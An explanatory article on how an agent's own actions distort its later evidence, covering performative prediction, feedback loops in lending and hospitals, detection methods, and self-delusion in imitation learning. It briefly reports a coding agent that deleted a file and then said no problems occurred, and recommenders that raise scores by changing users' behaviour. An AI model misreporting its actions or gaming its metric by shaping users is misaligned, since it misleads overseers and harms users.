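# How an agent's own actions distort the evidence it later receives

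## What it means for an agent to change its own evidence

A bank uses a statistical model to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to default, or stop repaying. When the estimate is high, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the payments harder to meet and default more likely. If the applicant does default, the bank adds the case to its records, where it counts as a sign that the model was right. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) made this example standard in machine learning.

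The bank has caused a self-induced observation shift, which is a change in the evidence an agent receives caused by its own actions, predictions or edits. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it has observed, such as a bank, a driver, a robot or a computer program. Agents usually find their mistakes by comparing what they expected with what happened. That comparison becomes unreliable when the mistake itself has influenced what happened.

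*Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on one part of the bank's loop, the effect of the interest rate on default. A large Mexican bank randomly assigned 144,000 existing cardholders to annual rates between 15% and 45% for 26 months. Cutting the rate from 45% to 15% lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, from a base of 19%. Regulators at the Mexican central bank had predicted a fall of 8.6 points. The rate made no difference to default among the newest borrowers, who defaulted about twice as often as long-standing ones.

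The effect averages about one twelfth of a point of default for each point of interest over the 30-point cut. Suppose the bank added one point of interest for every point of predicted risk. The feedback strength (b), meaning how far the average outcome moves when the prediction moves by one unit, would then be about 0.08. A model that overstated a borrower's risk by ten points would cause less than one point of extra default, so most of the error would still show in the repayment records. Castellanos and colleagues attribute the small effect to the small change in borrowers' cash flow, so feedback could be stronger where the payments are larger.

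### Terms

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. The bank's policy is its schedule of interest rates for each level of estimated risk. The training data are the examples a model learns from, here past borrowers' finances and whether they repaid. A loss is a number that measures how far a prediction was from the outcome. With squared loss, a model that gives a borrower a 0.2 chance of default scores 0.04 if the borrower repays and 0.64 if the borrower defaults. Training adjusts the model until its average loss on the training data is low.

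Low average loss on old data is useful only if new data resemble the old. Distribution shift is a change in how often different kinds of cases occur, or in how inputs and outcomes are related. Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. Concept shift is a change in the outcome that follows from a given input. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives hospital examples of both. A system that sorts patients by urgency may cause covariate shift by changing which patients arrive, while the link between symptoms and illness stays the same. A system that flags patients likely to return after discharge may cause concept shift by prompting staff to give them extra care, so that patients with the same features now return less often.

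The induced distribution is the distribution of situations or data that arises when a given policy or model is in use. The concept is unnecessary in textbook machine learning, which assumes that the data come from a fixed source that predictions cannot affect. When that assumption fails, each policy has its own induced distribution, and data gathered under one policy may be a poor test of another.

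A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents built on large language models (LLMs) as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The tools may read a file, search the web or run a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model requests a tool, a surrounding program called a harness runs it and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. One session may include hundreds of these steps.

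The context is the text a language model reads when producing its next output, including its own earlier output. Its length is limited, so when a session approaches the limit, many harnesses have the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary. This is called compaction. Persistent state consists of the files, databases, logs and notes that outlast a single step and are read again later by the agent. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes memory as the layer that controls what stays in the context, what is reduced to a summary and what moves to storage. This also determines what evidence the agent will have later.

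### Four points at which an action reaches later evidence

An action can change the outcome, the situations the agent meets, the cases or views it observes, or the stored record.

A medical forecast can change the outcome, as the bank's interest rate does. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. The hospital's data contain a correct prediction but not the result of continued treatment, which someone checking the model would need.

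A robot moving among people or other robots can change the situations it meets. Suppose engineers let it drive with no safety margin, measure the errors in its forecasts of the others' movements, and use those errors to set a margin. The margin suits the traffic they measured, but the robot now drives more cautiously and the others respond to its caution, which changes the traffic. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift, meaning a shift caused by a change in the system's own controller.

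An employer that hires with the help of an algorithm learns how the people it hired perform, but not how the others would have done. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives this example along with lenders, who see repayment only on loans they granted, and police forces, which record crime in the neighbourhoods they patrol. This is called selective feedback, meaning that the agent sees outcomes only for the cases on which it took a certain action. Rejecting candidates doesn't change their ability, only what the employer can learn about it.

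The stored record can change after the agent has observed everything correctly. In one of the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a coding agent erased a file and then stated that no problems had occurred. Anyone who relied on that statement, including the agent at a later step, would be working from a false account. Compaction, in which the harness shortens a long session, can have a similar effect without any false statement. In 28 of the reports, it removed a user's instruction from the context.

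Fixing the problem at one of these points may not fix it at another. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a bank might account for the effect of its interest rates by predicting default at a stated rate. That would not supply repayment data for applicants it refused or restore a deleted file. Nor would it help if customers rearranged their finances to suit the model, another difficulty the paper raises. Pagan and colleagues draw finer distinctions, separating effects on who enters the system, on people's actual characteristics and on the measured features that stand in for those characteristics. They also find that several feedback loops can run at once.

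### Self-fulfilling, self-negating and self-blinding loops

A changed observation becomes part of a loop when it influences the agent's later predictions or actions. Pagan and colleagues require this in the lending case. A higher interest rate may cause a default, but this creates a loop only if someone uses that default again, for instance to retrain the model.

In a self-fulfilling loop, acting on a belief makes the belief come true. For example, a video service predicts that a visitor will like a certain video and puts it at the top of the page, where the visitor is more likely to click it. A click confirms the prediction and may lead the service to promote the video again. Some clicks would have happened without the top placement, but the click count alone cannot show how many.

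In a self-negating loop, acting on a prediction prevents the predicted outcome. In the readmission example from Fybish and Susnjak, a warning leads the hospital to arrange follow-up care, and the care keeps the patient from coming back. The warning then looks like a false alarm in the records. If the hospital retrained the model on such cases without recording who had received the care, the model could learn to classify these patients as low risk. Staff might then stop the follow-up visits that had prevented readmission.

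In a self-blinding loop, an agent's actions remove the observations that could show whether it is right. Pagan and colleagues describe voice assistants that understand native speakers better than non-native speakers. Non-native speakers give up on the product, so the company receives recordings mostly from native speakers. Retraining on those recordings may make the model even worse for the people who left. Average accuracy among the remaining users can rise simply because the people the model served badly are no longer counted.

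The error rate is not a reliable way to detect a loop. Self-fulfilling loops can lower it, self-negating loops can raise it when a prediction leads someone to prevent the predicted outcome, and self-blinding loops can keep the worst errors from being counted. A single bank may have all three. A high interest rate causes some defaults, a call from an adviser prevents others, and refusing a loan leaves no repayment history to examine.

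### Telling the agent's effect from ordinary drift

Much distribution shift would happen whatever the agent did. For example, populations age, and software companies change the interfaces that agents' tools depend on. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists these interface changes among the main sources of shift for agents that use tools. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give another example, a crash-prediction system that learned from summer data and is then used on snowy roads.

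Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. Their main example is a system that recommends content and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. The system's score can rise because its predictions improve or because its users change in ways that make them easier to predict, for instance if inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away. The experiments test when training leads a system to raise its score by changing its users. The paper grew out of a May 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, written with Shane Legg.

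The term is close in meaning to self-induced observation shift, which also covers edits to records and memory. It is broader than performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome or population it predicts, because an algorithm can alter its inputs without predicting anything.

Distinguishing self-induced shift from drift requires comparing what happened with what would have happened had the agent acted differently. The timing of a change is only weak evidence that the agent caused it. In the Mexican data, losing a formal job raised a cardholder's chance of default by 7.6 percentage points over the next 18 months, about seven times the effect of the 30-point change in interest rate over the same period, and 43% of the formally employed borrowers lost such a job. A bank that saw defaults climb after it introduced a new pricing model would therefore have good reason to look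 at layoffs before blaming its prices.

### Why the shift is often wanted

An agent that has much effect on its surroundings also changes some of what it later observes. A good driver, for example, should see more open road than a bad one, who more often drifts towards the kerb or gets too close to other cars. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, designers normally want the system to steer itself into better situations.

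People can also make predictions to change the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss American school districts that estimate each student's chance of graduating to find and help those at risk. If a student graduates after such help, the forecast looks less accurate even though the programme may have worked. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) calls this influence "a feature, not a bug", since people forecast illness and poverty largely to reduce them.

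Krueger and colleagues judge a shift by whether it serves the system's purpose. A device that warns drivers of an imminent collision should lead them to avoid the collision it predicts, but a news recommender meant to predict its readers' existing interests should not change those interests. This test is sensible, but it depends on someone having stated the system's purpose, which a score such as click accuracy does not specify.

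Even when an agent's actions change outcomes as intended, they can leave it with poor evidence. A careful driver has few recent skids to learn from. A school that helps every at-risk student can no longer observe how those students would have done without help, so it cannot tell from graduation figures alone whether its forecasts were accurate or whether the help was needed.

### Earlier work in the social sciences

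Economists and sociologists studied these loops long before machine learning researchers did. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting", excerpted in English in 2012) that economic forecasting could not succeed with theory and statistics alone. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), his reason was that people would act on any forecast published with enough authority, and their actions would alter the outcome.

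In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied by showing that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it. Let the forecast y be a number between 0 and 1, and let R(y) be the outcome of publishing y, also between 0 and 1. The difference R(y) − y is then zero or above at y = 0 and zero or below at y = 1. If R has no jumps, the difference must equal zero somewhere, and a forecast published at that point comes true. Suppose drivers avoid roads they expect to be busy, so that forecasting a congestion level y on some road produces an actual level of 0.8 − 0.6y. A forecast of 0.5 then produces a level of 0.5.

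The proof answers Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, but it does not show that the forecast is a good one to make. Several forecasts might each come true if made, with very different consequences.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton imagined a sound bank in 1932 that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. The bank would have survived if they had expected it to. Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a false view of a situation that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the view true. He called the result a "reign of error", because the person who spread the false view can point to events as proof. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) credits Merton with coining the term and notes that later writers renamed the idea, including Karl Popper, who called it the "Oedipus effect". In a footnote,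 Merton also named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that prevents the predicted event.

A robot that pushes a box because of its own forecast changes what its camera will see next, whether or not anyone believes the forecast. Merton thought predictions could change what they predict only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. That is true of predictions that, unlike the robot's, affect events only through people who believe them.

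Merton applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination. White trade unionists excluded Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Excluded from the unions and from many jobs, some Black workers took the work that employers offered during strikes, and the unionists cited this as confirmation. As a rough test, Merton pointed to industries where unions had since admitted Black workers. Strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared there, as one would expect if the exclusion had been producing the evidence used to justify it.

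## Testing whether a system is shaping its own evidence

Merton checked the trade unionists' claim by looking at industries where the exclusion had ended. Tests for a self-induced observation shift similarly compare the evidence with a system in use to the evidence without it. Checking that the system's predictions are still accurate is no substitute for this comparison, because the harm a system does can make its predictions more accurate.

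### Why accuracy after deployment can mislead

In a hypothetical example, a hospital treats 100 patients with the same serious illness, and a model flags 50 of them as high risk. Of the flagged patients, 20 die (40%), and of the unflagged patients, 10 die (20%). The treatment is scarce and hard on patients, so the hospital stops giving it to those the model flags. Among the next 100 patients, who are just as ill as the first, 30 of the 50 flagged patients die (60%) and 10 of the 50 unflagged patients die (20%), which is ten more deaths than before.

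Hospitals often judge such a model by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of deaths the model flags against the share of survivors it flags, as the threshold for flagging varies. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

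In the first group, 30 deaths and 70 survivors make 2,100 pairs. In 800 pairs, only the patient who died had a flag, and another 1,000 pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUC is therefore (800 + 500) / 2,100, or 0.62. In the second group, 1,200 of the 2,400 pairs are correct and 1,000 are ties, so the AUC is 0.71. Withholding treatment raised the AUC by widening the gap in death rates between flagged and unflagged patients.

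Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens. Their example is a cancer centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients expected to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond to it better. The paper's mathematical result covers a simple setting. Before the model was introduced, either every patient received the treatment or none did. The model divides patients by one yes-or-no feature, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment then changes, so you can tell from whether the AUC rises or falls if that group gained or lost.

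| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only low-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |
| No one treated | Only low-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |

The hospital above belongs in the first row. The last row matters as much in practice, because a model that directs a helpful new treatment to high-risk patients will lower its own AUC, and a hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw the model. In experiments with simulated data, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. They recommend the table only for judging a model already put into use without a proper trial.

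Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, is more revealing here. If the model gave flagged patients a 40% chance of dying, the 60% death rate shows that something changed. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it doesn't change treatment, or changes it only for patients whose outcomes don't depend on it. Any model that changes outcomes will therefore lose calibration, including one that saves lives. Retraining would also hide the mismatch. A model trained on the second 100 patients would predict 60% for the flagged group, the hospital would keep withholding treatment, and the predictions would match the death rate.

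### A procedure

The first step is to list every path from the system's output to its later input. In the hospital, a flag may lead a doctor to withhold treatment, which changes the outcome. It may lead a family to move the patient to a hospice, so that the death never enters the hospital's records. A doctor may also copy the flag into the patient's notes, where a second model reads it. The list helps testers decide what to measure, since a count of deaths in the hospital would miss the hospice patients. But the list will rarely be complete. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, point out that in large industrial systems many classifiers feed into one another, and engineers cannot realistically foresee every path. A good test should therefore also detect paths that nobody listed.

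Next, name the data that would exist without the system. For the hospital, this means the deaths among flagged patients if doctors had never seen the flags. The software can still compute the flags and hide them, so that staff can later identify the patients to compare. Wager and colleagues write the same idea as a formula, in which ŷ is a prediction, t is the time and the square brackets hold what the system published:

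feedback = ŷ(t+1)[ŷ(t)] − ŷ(t+1)[nothing]

The second term is the prediction the system would have made next if it had published nothing. Nobody can observe both terms for the same case, so nobody can tell from a single patient's record whether a prediction caused a death. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. If a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment, the record looks the same whether or not the patient would have died anyway.

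The third step is to choose a comparison that can stand in for the missing data, and the fourth is to measure the difference and its margin of error. Suppose the hospital hid the flags for a random half of the flagged patients, who then received treatment as before. It should see death rates of about 40% and 60% in the two halves. With only 25 patients in each half, chance could easily produce a gap that large. About 95 patients in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

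Showing that a repair has worked takes more patients. With 95 in each group, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so a measured difference of zero would still be compatible with serious harm. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 740 in each group.

A difference over time may also have other sources. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares a model's inputs, since either can cause the same shift in the data. In experiments with simulated faults, separating them generally improved estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would improve it. The method doesn't look for shifts the model itself causes. Comparing two random groups that share the same software largely cancels out population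 changes and software faults, because these affect both groups alike.

### Choosing a comparison

| Comparison | Main cost | What it can show | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from before deployment | Little, if the records exist | That the evidence has changed | Something else changed at the same time |
| Random group not exposed to the system | The group goes without any benefit | The system's whole effect on those exposed | Effects spread from one group to the other |
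| Random variation of the output | Slightly worse output for many cases | How far the evidence moves when the output moves | Effects common to every output stay hidden |
| Switching the system off | Everyone loses the service | The effect on a whole population | Other changes during the pause, and lasting effects of past use |

Data from before deployment also goes out of date. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that decides who may receive ECMO, a form of life support in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model excludes patients with a predicted survival of less than 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO later improved enough to save these patients, nobody would notice, because none of them would receive it and the old records would still show such patients dying.

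Another option is to look for a comparison group in current records. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and identifying patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. This may reduce the problem, but doctors who go against a prediction usually have a reason, such as a patient who looks stronger than the score would indicate. Those patients may do better than the others would have done if treated.

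*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of patients who receive no risk score and whose records supply the data for the next version of the model. The hospital has to create this group deliberately, because patients who received a score but no treatment cannot replace it. If the group is too small, the updated score will be inaccurate for everyone else, and if it is too large, more patients than necessary go without a score.

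Withholding scores from a group of patients is hardest to justify ethically where the group is most useful. According to *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024), when lacking a score is dangerous for a patient, having an inaccurate one is usually dangerous too. Asking for volunteers avoids some ethical objections, but volunteers may differ from other patients, and a model trained on them could then harm everyone else. Enrolling patients without their consent could damage trust in the health system.

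Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard a cluster randomised trial as the best test of whether a model is safe to use. Researchers give a random selection of clinicians access to the model, then compare the average outcomes of their patients with those of the other clinicians' patients. Randomising clinicians rather than patients also helps because a doctor who sees flags for half of the ward may soon guess which of the other patients the model would have flagged.

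Varying the output at random doesn't require withholding the system from anyone. Wager and colleagues add a small random number, ν, to each prediction before the system uses it, and check whether the next prediction moves with it. Nothing else in the world is related to ν, so a lasting correlation must come from feedback. If raising today's prediction by one unit raises the next by β, then

β ≈ Cov(next prediction, ν) / Var(ν)

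where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together, and Var is the variance. The standard error is about s / (σ√n), where s is the standard deviation of the next predictions, σ is that of the noise and n is the number of cases. Using outcomes in place of the next predictions gives the feedback strength b, which it is also possible to estimate from successive retrainings.

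Suppose the bank with the risk-based interest rates wanted to measure a feedback strength of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.02. Its default rate is 19%, so s is about 0.39. The bank would need about 38,000 borrowers if the noise had a standard deviation of ten percentage points of predicted risk, and about 3.8 million if it had a standard deviation of one point. But because the bank adds one point of interest per point of risk, with the larger noise it would charge many borrowers a rate ten points too high or too low.

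Wager and colleagues tried the method on logs from a search engine's classifier. They added artificial feedback to about half of roughly 100,000 records, and the method recovered the general shape of that feedback. The pilot shows that the method can find feedback of a realistic size, but it does not show that the search engine had any of its own. If using the system raised every later prediction by the same amount, whatever the output had been, the method could not detect this from the noise.

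Switching the system off would reveal whether it is shaping its own evidence, even when people affect one another. On a congested road, for example, hiding a forecast from a few drivers would still leave them in the traffic that the other drivers cause. Wager and colleagues decided against switching the system off because predictors are often built so deeply into other software that it is unclear what that software should do without them.

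A pause also cannot undo lasting effects. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that earns a reward of 8 for walking through a daily task and 10 for running, but running wears out its motors, and rest does not repair them. Suppose each run cuts all later rewards by 5%. If the robot runs every day for five days, running on the sixth earns 7.7, less than the 8 it would earn if it had always walked. Walking that day would earn only 6.2, so a program that attributes the decline to outside causes will keep choosing to run.

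Chandak and colleagues show how to estimate an agent's effect from logs, without a new experiment. Their method requires that the way performance changes over time stays the same, and that a policy's current performance is enough to predict how it will change next. Every action the new policy would take must also appear often enough in the logs. If a robot has always run, for example, its logs contain no evidence about how its motors fare when it walks.

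### Retraining on altered records

When an organisation retrains a model on its own records, the model's undetected effect on those records can damage the next version. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. The loop is self-negating, as in the readmission example. Doctors act on a correct warning, and the record then shows a patient who had signs of danger but lived.

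The study's 2022 preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, describes the method in detail. The researchers divided the Boston records into ten periods and trained a model on the first to predict death. In the next period, they changed a fraction of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. After each retraining, they set the model's threshold to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors correctly left unflagged.

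Vaid and colleagues simulated a model whose warnings prevented 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted. After one retraining, its specificity was 0.27, compared with 0.44 in a simulation where the model had no effect, so it would flag 73% of survivors instead of 56%. Most of the decline came in the first two or three retrainings. Across the conditions they simulated, they report a relative loss of specificity of 9% to 39% after one retraining.

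Prevented deaths may not account for all of this. The simulation also changed 1% of correctly predicted survivals to deaths to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model predicted they would survive. Those extra deaths occur among patients who look healthy, so a model that must catch 90% of deaths has to flag many more people.

One model can also distort the data another model relies on. In a second simulation, a model warned of acute kidney injury, and the researchers then trained a new model to predict deaths. The training data included 1,074 deaths, 404 of them linked to a kidney injury. When the first model's warnings prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those 404 patients survived, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. A hospital could cause this problem without ever retraining a model on data that the same model had affected.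 In a third simulation, two models ran at once, and acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition enough to make the other's prediction out of date, which reduced accuracy by 1% to 28%.

Vaid and colleagues tried two fixes. One gave the model an extra input showing whether staff had acted on an earlier prediction, but the models relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients. The other removed patients whose earlier predictions staff had acted on from the training data, which left fewer examples of serious illness. Neither fully restored performance. The researchers recommend that hospitals record when staff act on a prediction. These records would show which outcomes the model may have altered, but a hospital would still need a comparison group to learn what would have happened if staff had not acted.

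### Detecting performative drift in a data stream

Some systems, such as spam filters and fraud detectors, receive a continuous stream of cases. Engineers already use programs that detect changes in such streams, but these programs do not identify the cause. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) built a detector for performative drift, which refers to changes in the stream caused by a model's predictions.

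The CheckerBoard method temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. It divides the range of one input, such as a loan applicant's income, into bands and predicts "yes" in one band and "no" in the next, regardless of the correct answer. After a set number of cases, it swaps the two. If approving loans encourages similar people to apply, applications from a band should become more common while its prediction is "yes" and less common after the swap. Ordinary drift would follow the swaps only by coincidence. The program compares the first and last 100 cases of each trial, separating cases the pattern predicted correctly from those it predicted incorrectly. A statistical test then checks whether these two groups changed differently.

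This method works only if people react within a single trial, their reactions bring new cases similar enough to the old ones to fall in the same band, and outside changes come no faster than the swaps. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested it on artificial streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 runs for each setting. In streams where predictions made similar cases rarer, it detected the strong effects in nearly every run and a moderate one in half of them. It detected the weakest effect in 4% of runs, but raised an alarm in 10% of runs with no effect. Across all the experiments, false alarms occurred in up to 20% of runs, although the researchers had set the statistical test at the 1% level. A single alarm is therefore worth investigating but doesn't prove that a loop exists.

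The researchers also added artificial drift to real data sets, because they knew of none with confirmed performative drift. The method did well on data about drinking water and loans but failed on credit card data in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent.

The standard detector ADWIN, which monitors the inputs, often detected the change more reliably than CheckerBoard but could not distinguish performative drift from other kinds. DDM, another standard detector, monitors the model's error rate and missed the drift in every test because that rate did not rise.

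CheckerBoard became less sensitive when it shared the stream with a working model. With one simple classifier, detection fell noticeably once the classifier handled a quarter of the cases, because the classifier's effect on the stream soon levelled off. A model that has already had its full effect no longer causes drift, even if the data would look very different without it. A random group not exposed to the model could still reveal this effect. CheckerBoard also makes deliberately wrong predictions, which might be tolerable in a film recommender but not in a hospital.

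### From a trial group to the wider population

Companies usually test a system on some of their users before releasing it to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied how misleading the results from such a sample can be when both the sample and the wider population react to predictions. They proved upper limits on the error. In the worst case these limits allow, the sampled users make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them false.

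Rodemann and colleagues give the example of a navigation app on trial in San Francisco. Suppose the trial users trust the app and behave as it predicts, so its forecasts look excellent and retraining strengthens the pattern. When the company releases the app across the whole Bay Area, drivers avoid the roads it predicts will be busy, and the forecasts fail. This is a mathematical extreme, and the researchers do not report seeing it happen, but a company cannot rule it out from good results among its existing users.

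The limit on the error grows with the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to predictions. A larger sample doesn't remove this part of the limit if the same share of people react. There is therefore a trade-off between changing people's behaviour and learning from it. For example, an employment agency that sends more people to job training may help more of them, but it learns less about how its predictions would work elsewhere.

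Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the size of the limit with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. Treating those changes as reactions to predictions, they calculated with 95% confidence that the model's average loss in the population would exceed its loss in the sample by no more than 0.3. The reactions accounted for 0.29 of that, although only 3% of the people had a change in their records. The guarantee is loose, since the loss is logarithmic and a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would score 0.69. The data did not include actual predictions, and some of the changes may have had other causes.

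For an organisation in this position, Rodemann and colleagues recommend using the model trained before the sample reacted, because it has the strongest guarantee, and using the later data to estimate how strongly the population will react. That estimate would be more reliable if the trial users were chosen at random from the whole population instead of being early adopters. Even a random trial would not reproduce the effect of a full release. For example, thousands of drivers who follow the same advice to leave a busy road can move the jam to another road, but a trial with a few drivers would barely change the traffic.

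## Why an agent should not read its own action as evidence

An agent can draw a false conclusion from its own action, before the action has had any effect, when it has learned from someone who knew more than it does. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on the records of an expert stock trader with private information. The expert buys only when the price is about to rise and sells only when it is about to fall, so every trade in the records makes a profit. The model lacks the private information and has to buy or sell at random, but it still predicts a profit each time.

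A model makes an error when it treats an action it generated as though the expert had chosen it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun had already described the problem in 2010.

### Seeing an action and setting it

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference between observing an event and causing it with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's example of a farm sprinkler. The sprinkler runs longer in dry seasons, so a visitor who sees it running can infer that the season is probably dry, but a visitor who turns it on learns nothing about the season. Turning it on is an intervention, which Pearl writes as do(sprinkler on). An intervention sets a variable from outside, so the variable's value carries no information about its usual causes.

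The probability of any combination of the four variables is a product with one factor for each:

P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(slippery | sprinkler, rain)

The vertical bar means "given". An intervention on the sprinkler deletes the second factor and leaves the others unchanged. Knowing which factor to delete requires knowing which variables cause which, and observations may not show this. Kaddour and colleagues note that a diagram with some of its arrows reversed can fit the same data equally well.

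### The prize-or-frog game

Ortega and colleagues illustrate self-delusion with a game in which one box holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens a box, and a model learns from records of many games. The records show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand. In the original game, the expert always opens the prize box. Suppose instead that the expert opens it 90% of the time, and that the prize is equally likely to be in either box.

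When the expert opens box 1, the model should become more confident that the prize is there:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now the model plays in the expert's place. The expert opened each box equally often, so the model picks a box at random, say box 1. If it conditions on that action, meaning it updates on it as on any other observation, the calculation above moves its belief that box 1 holds the prize from 0.5 to 0.9. But the pick was random, so it carries no information about which box holds the prize. Over many games, the model would expect a prize 90% of the time but find one only half the time.

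To see where the error enters, let θ be the box with the prize, a the box opened and o what is found in it. The two ways of updating are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "proportional to", and the results for the two boxes must add up to 1. The factor that drops out is P(a | θ), the expert's chance of opening box a when the prize is in box θ. It doesn't describe how the model made its choice. The model's own chance of picking a box is the same wherever the prize is, so it multiplies the figures for both boxes equally and cancels. The last factor stays, because what the model finds in the box is real evidence. In the paper's words, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

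An agent should still take its action into account when that action determines the hidden fact. If someone placed the prize in whichever box the model pointed to, the model would be right to be certain of the prize's location after pointing. The intervention formula gives the same answer once the causal order puts the action before the prize's placement.

### Why feedback may not correct the error

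Opening a box settles where the prize is, so the mistake lasts only a moment. It can last much longer when each result is only weak evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A model imitated an expert who pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Each run lasted 20 rounds, and the model wasn't told which arm was best. In three runs the model conditioned on its past actions, and it settled on a wrong arm in two of them. In another three it treated its past actions as interventions. It tried more arms at first in those runs, and was pulling the best one by the end of each.

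The table gives the calculated change in the odds that the arm just pulled, rather than a given one of the other four, is the best.

| Result of the pull | Conditioning on the action | Treating it as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The arm pays | Multiplied by 18 | Multiplied by 3 |
| The arm does not pay | Multiplied by 2 | Divided by 3 |

The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm when that arm is the best as when another arm is. An agent that conditions on its own actions applies this factor of six to every pull, so even a failure doubles the odds that the failed arm is the best. With this expert, feedback would have to be right about 90% of the time to outweigh the factor of six on average.

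Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran the same kind of game for 2,000 rounds, varying how reliable the expert and the feedback were. In some settings, the model that conditioned on its own actions did as well as the expert. In others, it chose an arm at random and kept repeating it, which was right one time in five. A slight change in either reliability level could make it fail where it had succeeded, so good results on one task would be weak evidence of good results on a similar one. The model that treated its actions as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

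Researchers on self-driving cars have repeatedly reported latching, this habit of copying the last action, in steering, braking and acceleration. Swamy and colleagues also reproduced it with a simulated running robot. The expert could see a target speed, while the imitator saw only whether it was going too fast or too slowly, so it needed some history to work out the target. But an imitator that had learned only from recordings ran worse when given its last five observations and actions, because that history also contained its own mistakes. An imitator that had practised on its own runs, with the expert labelling the right action, showed no such sharp decline.

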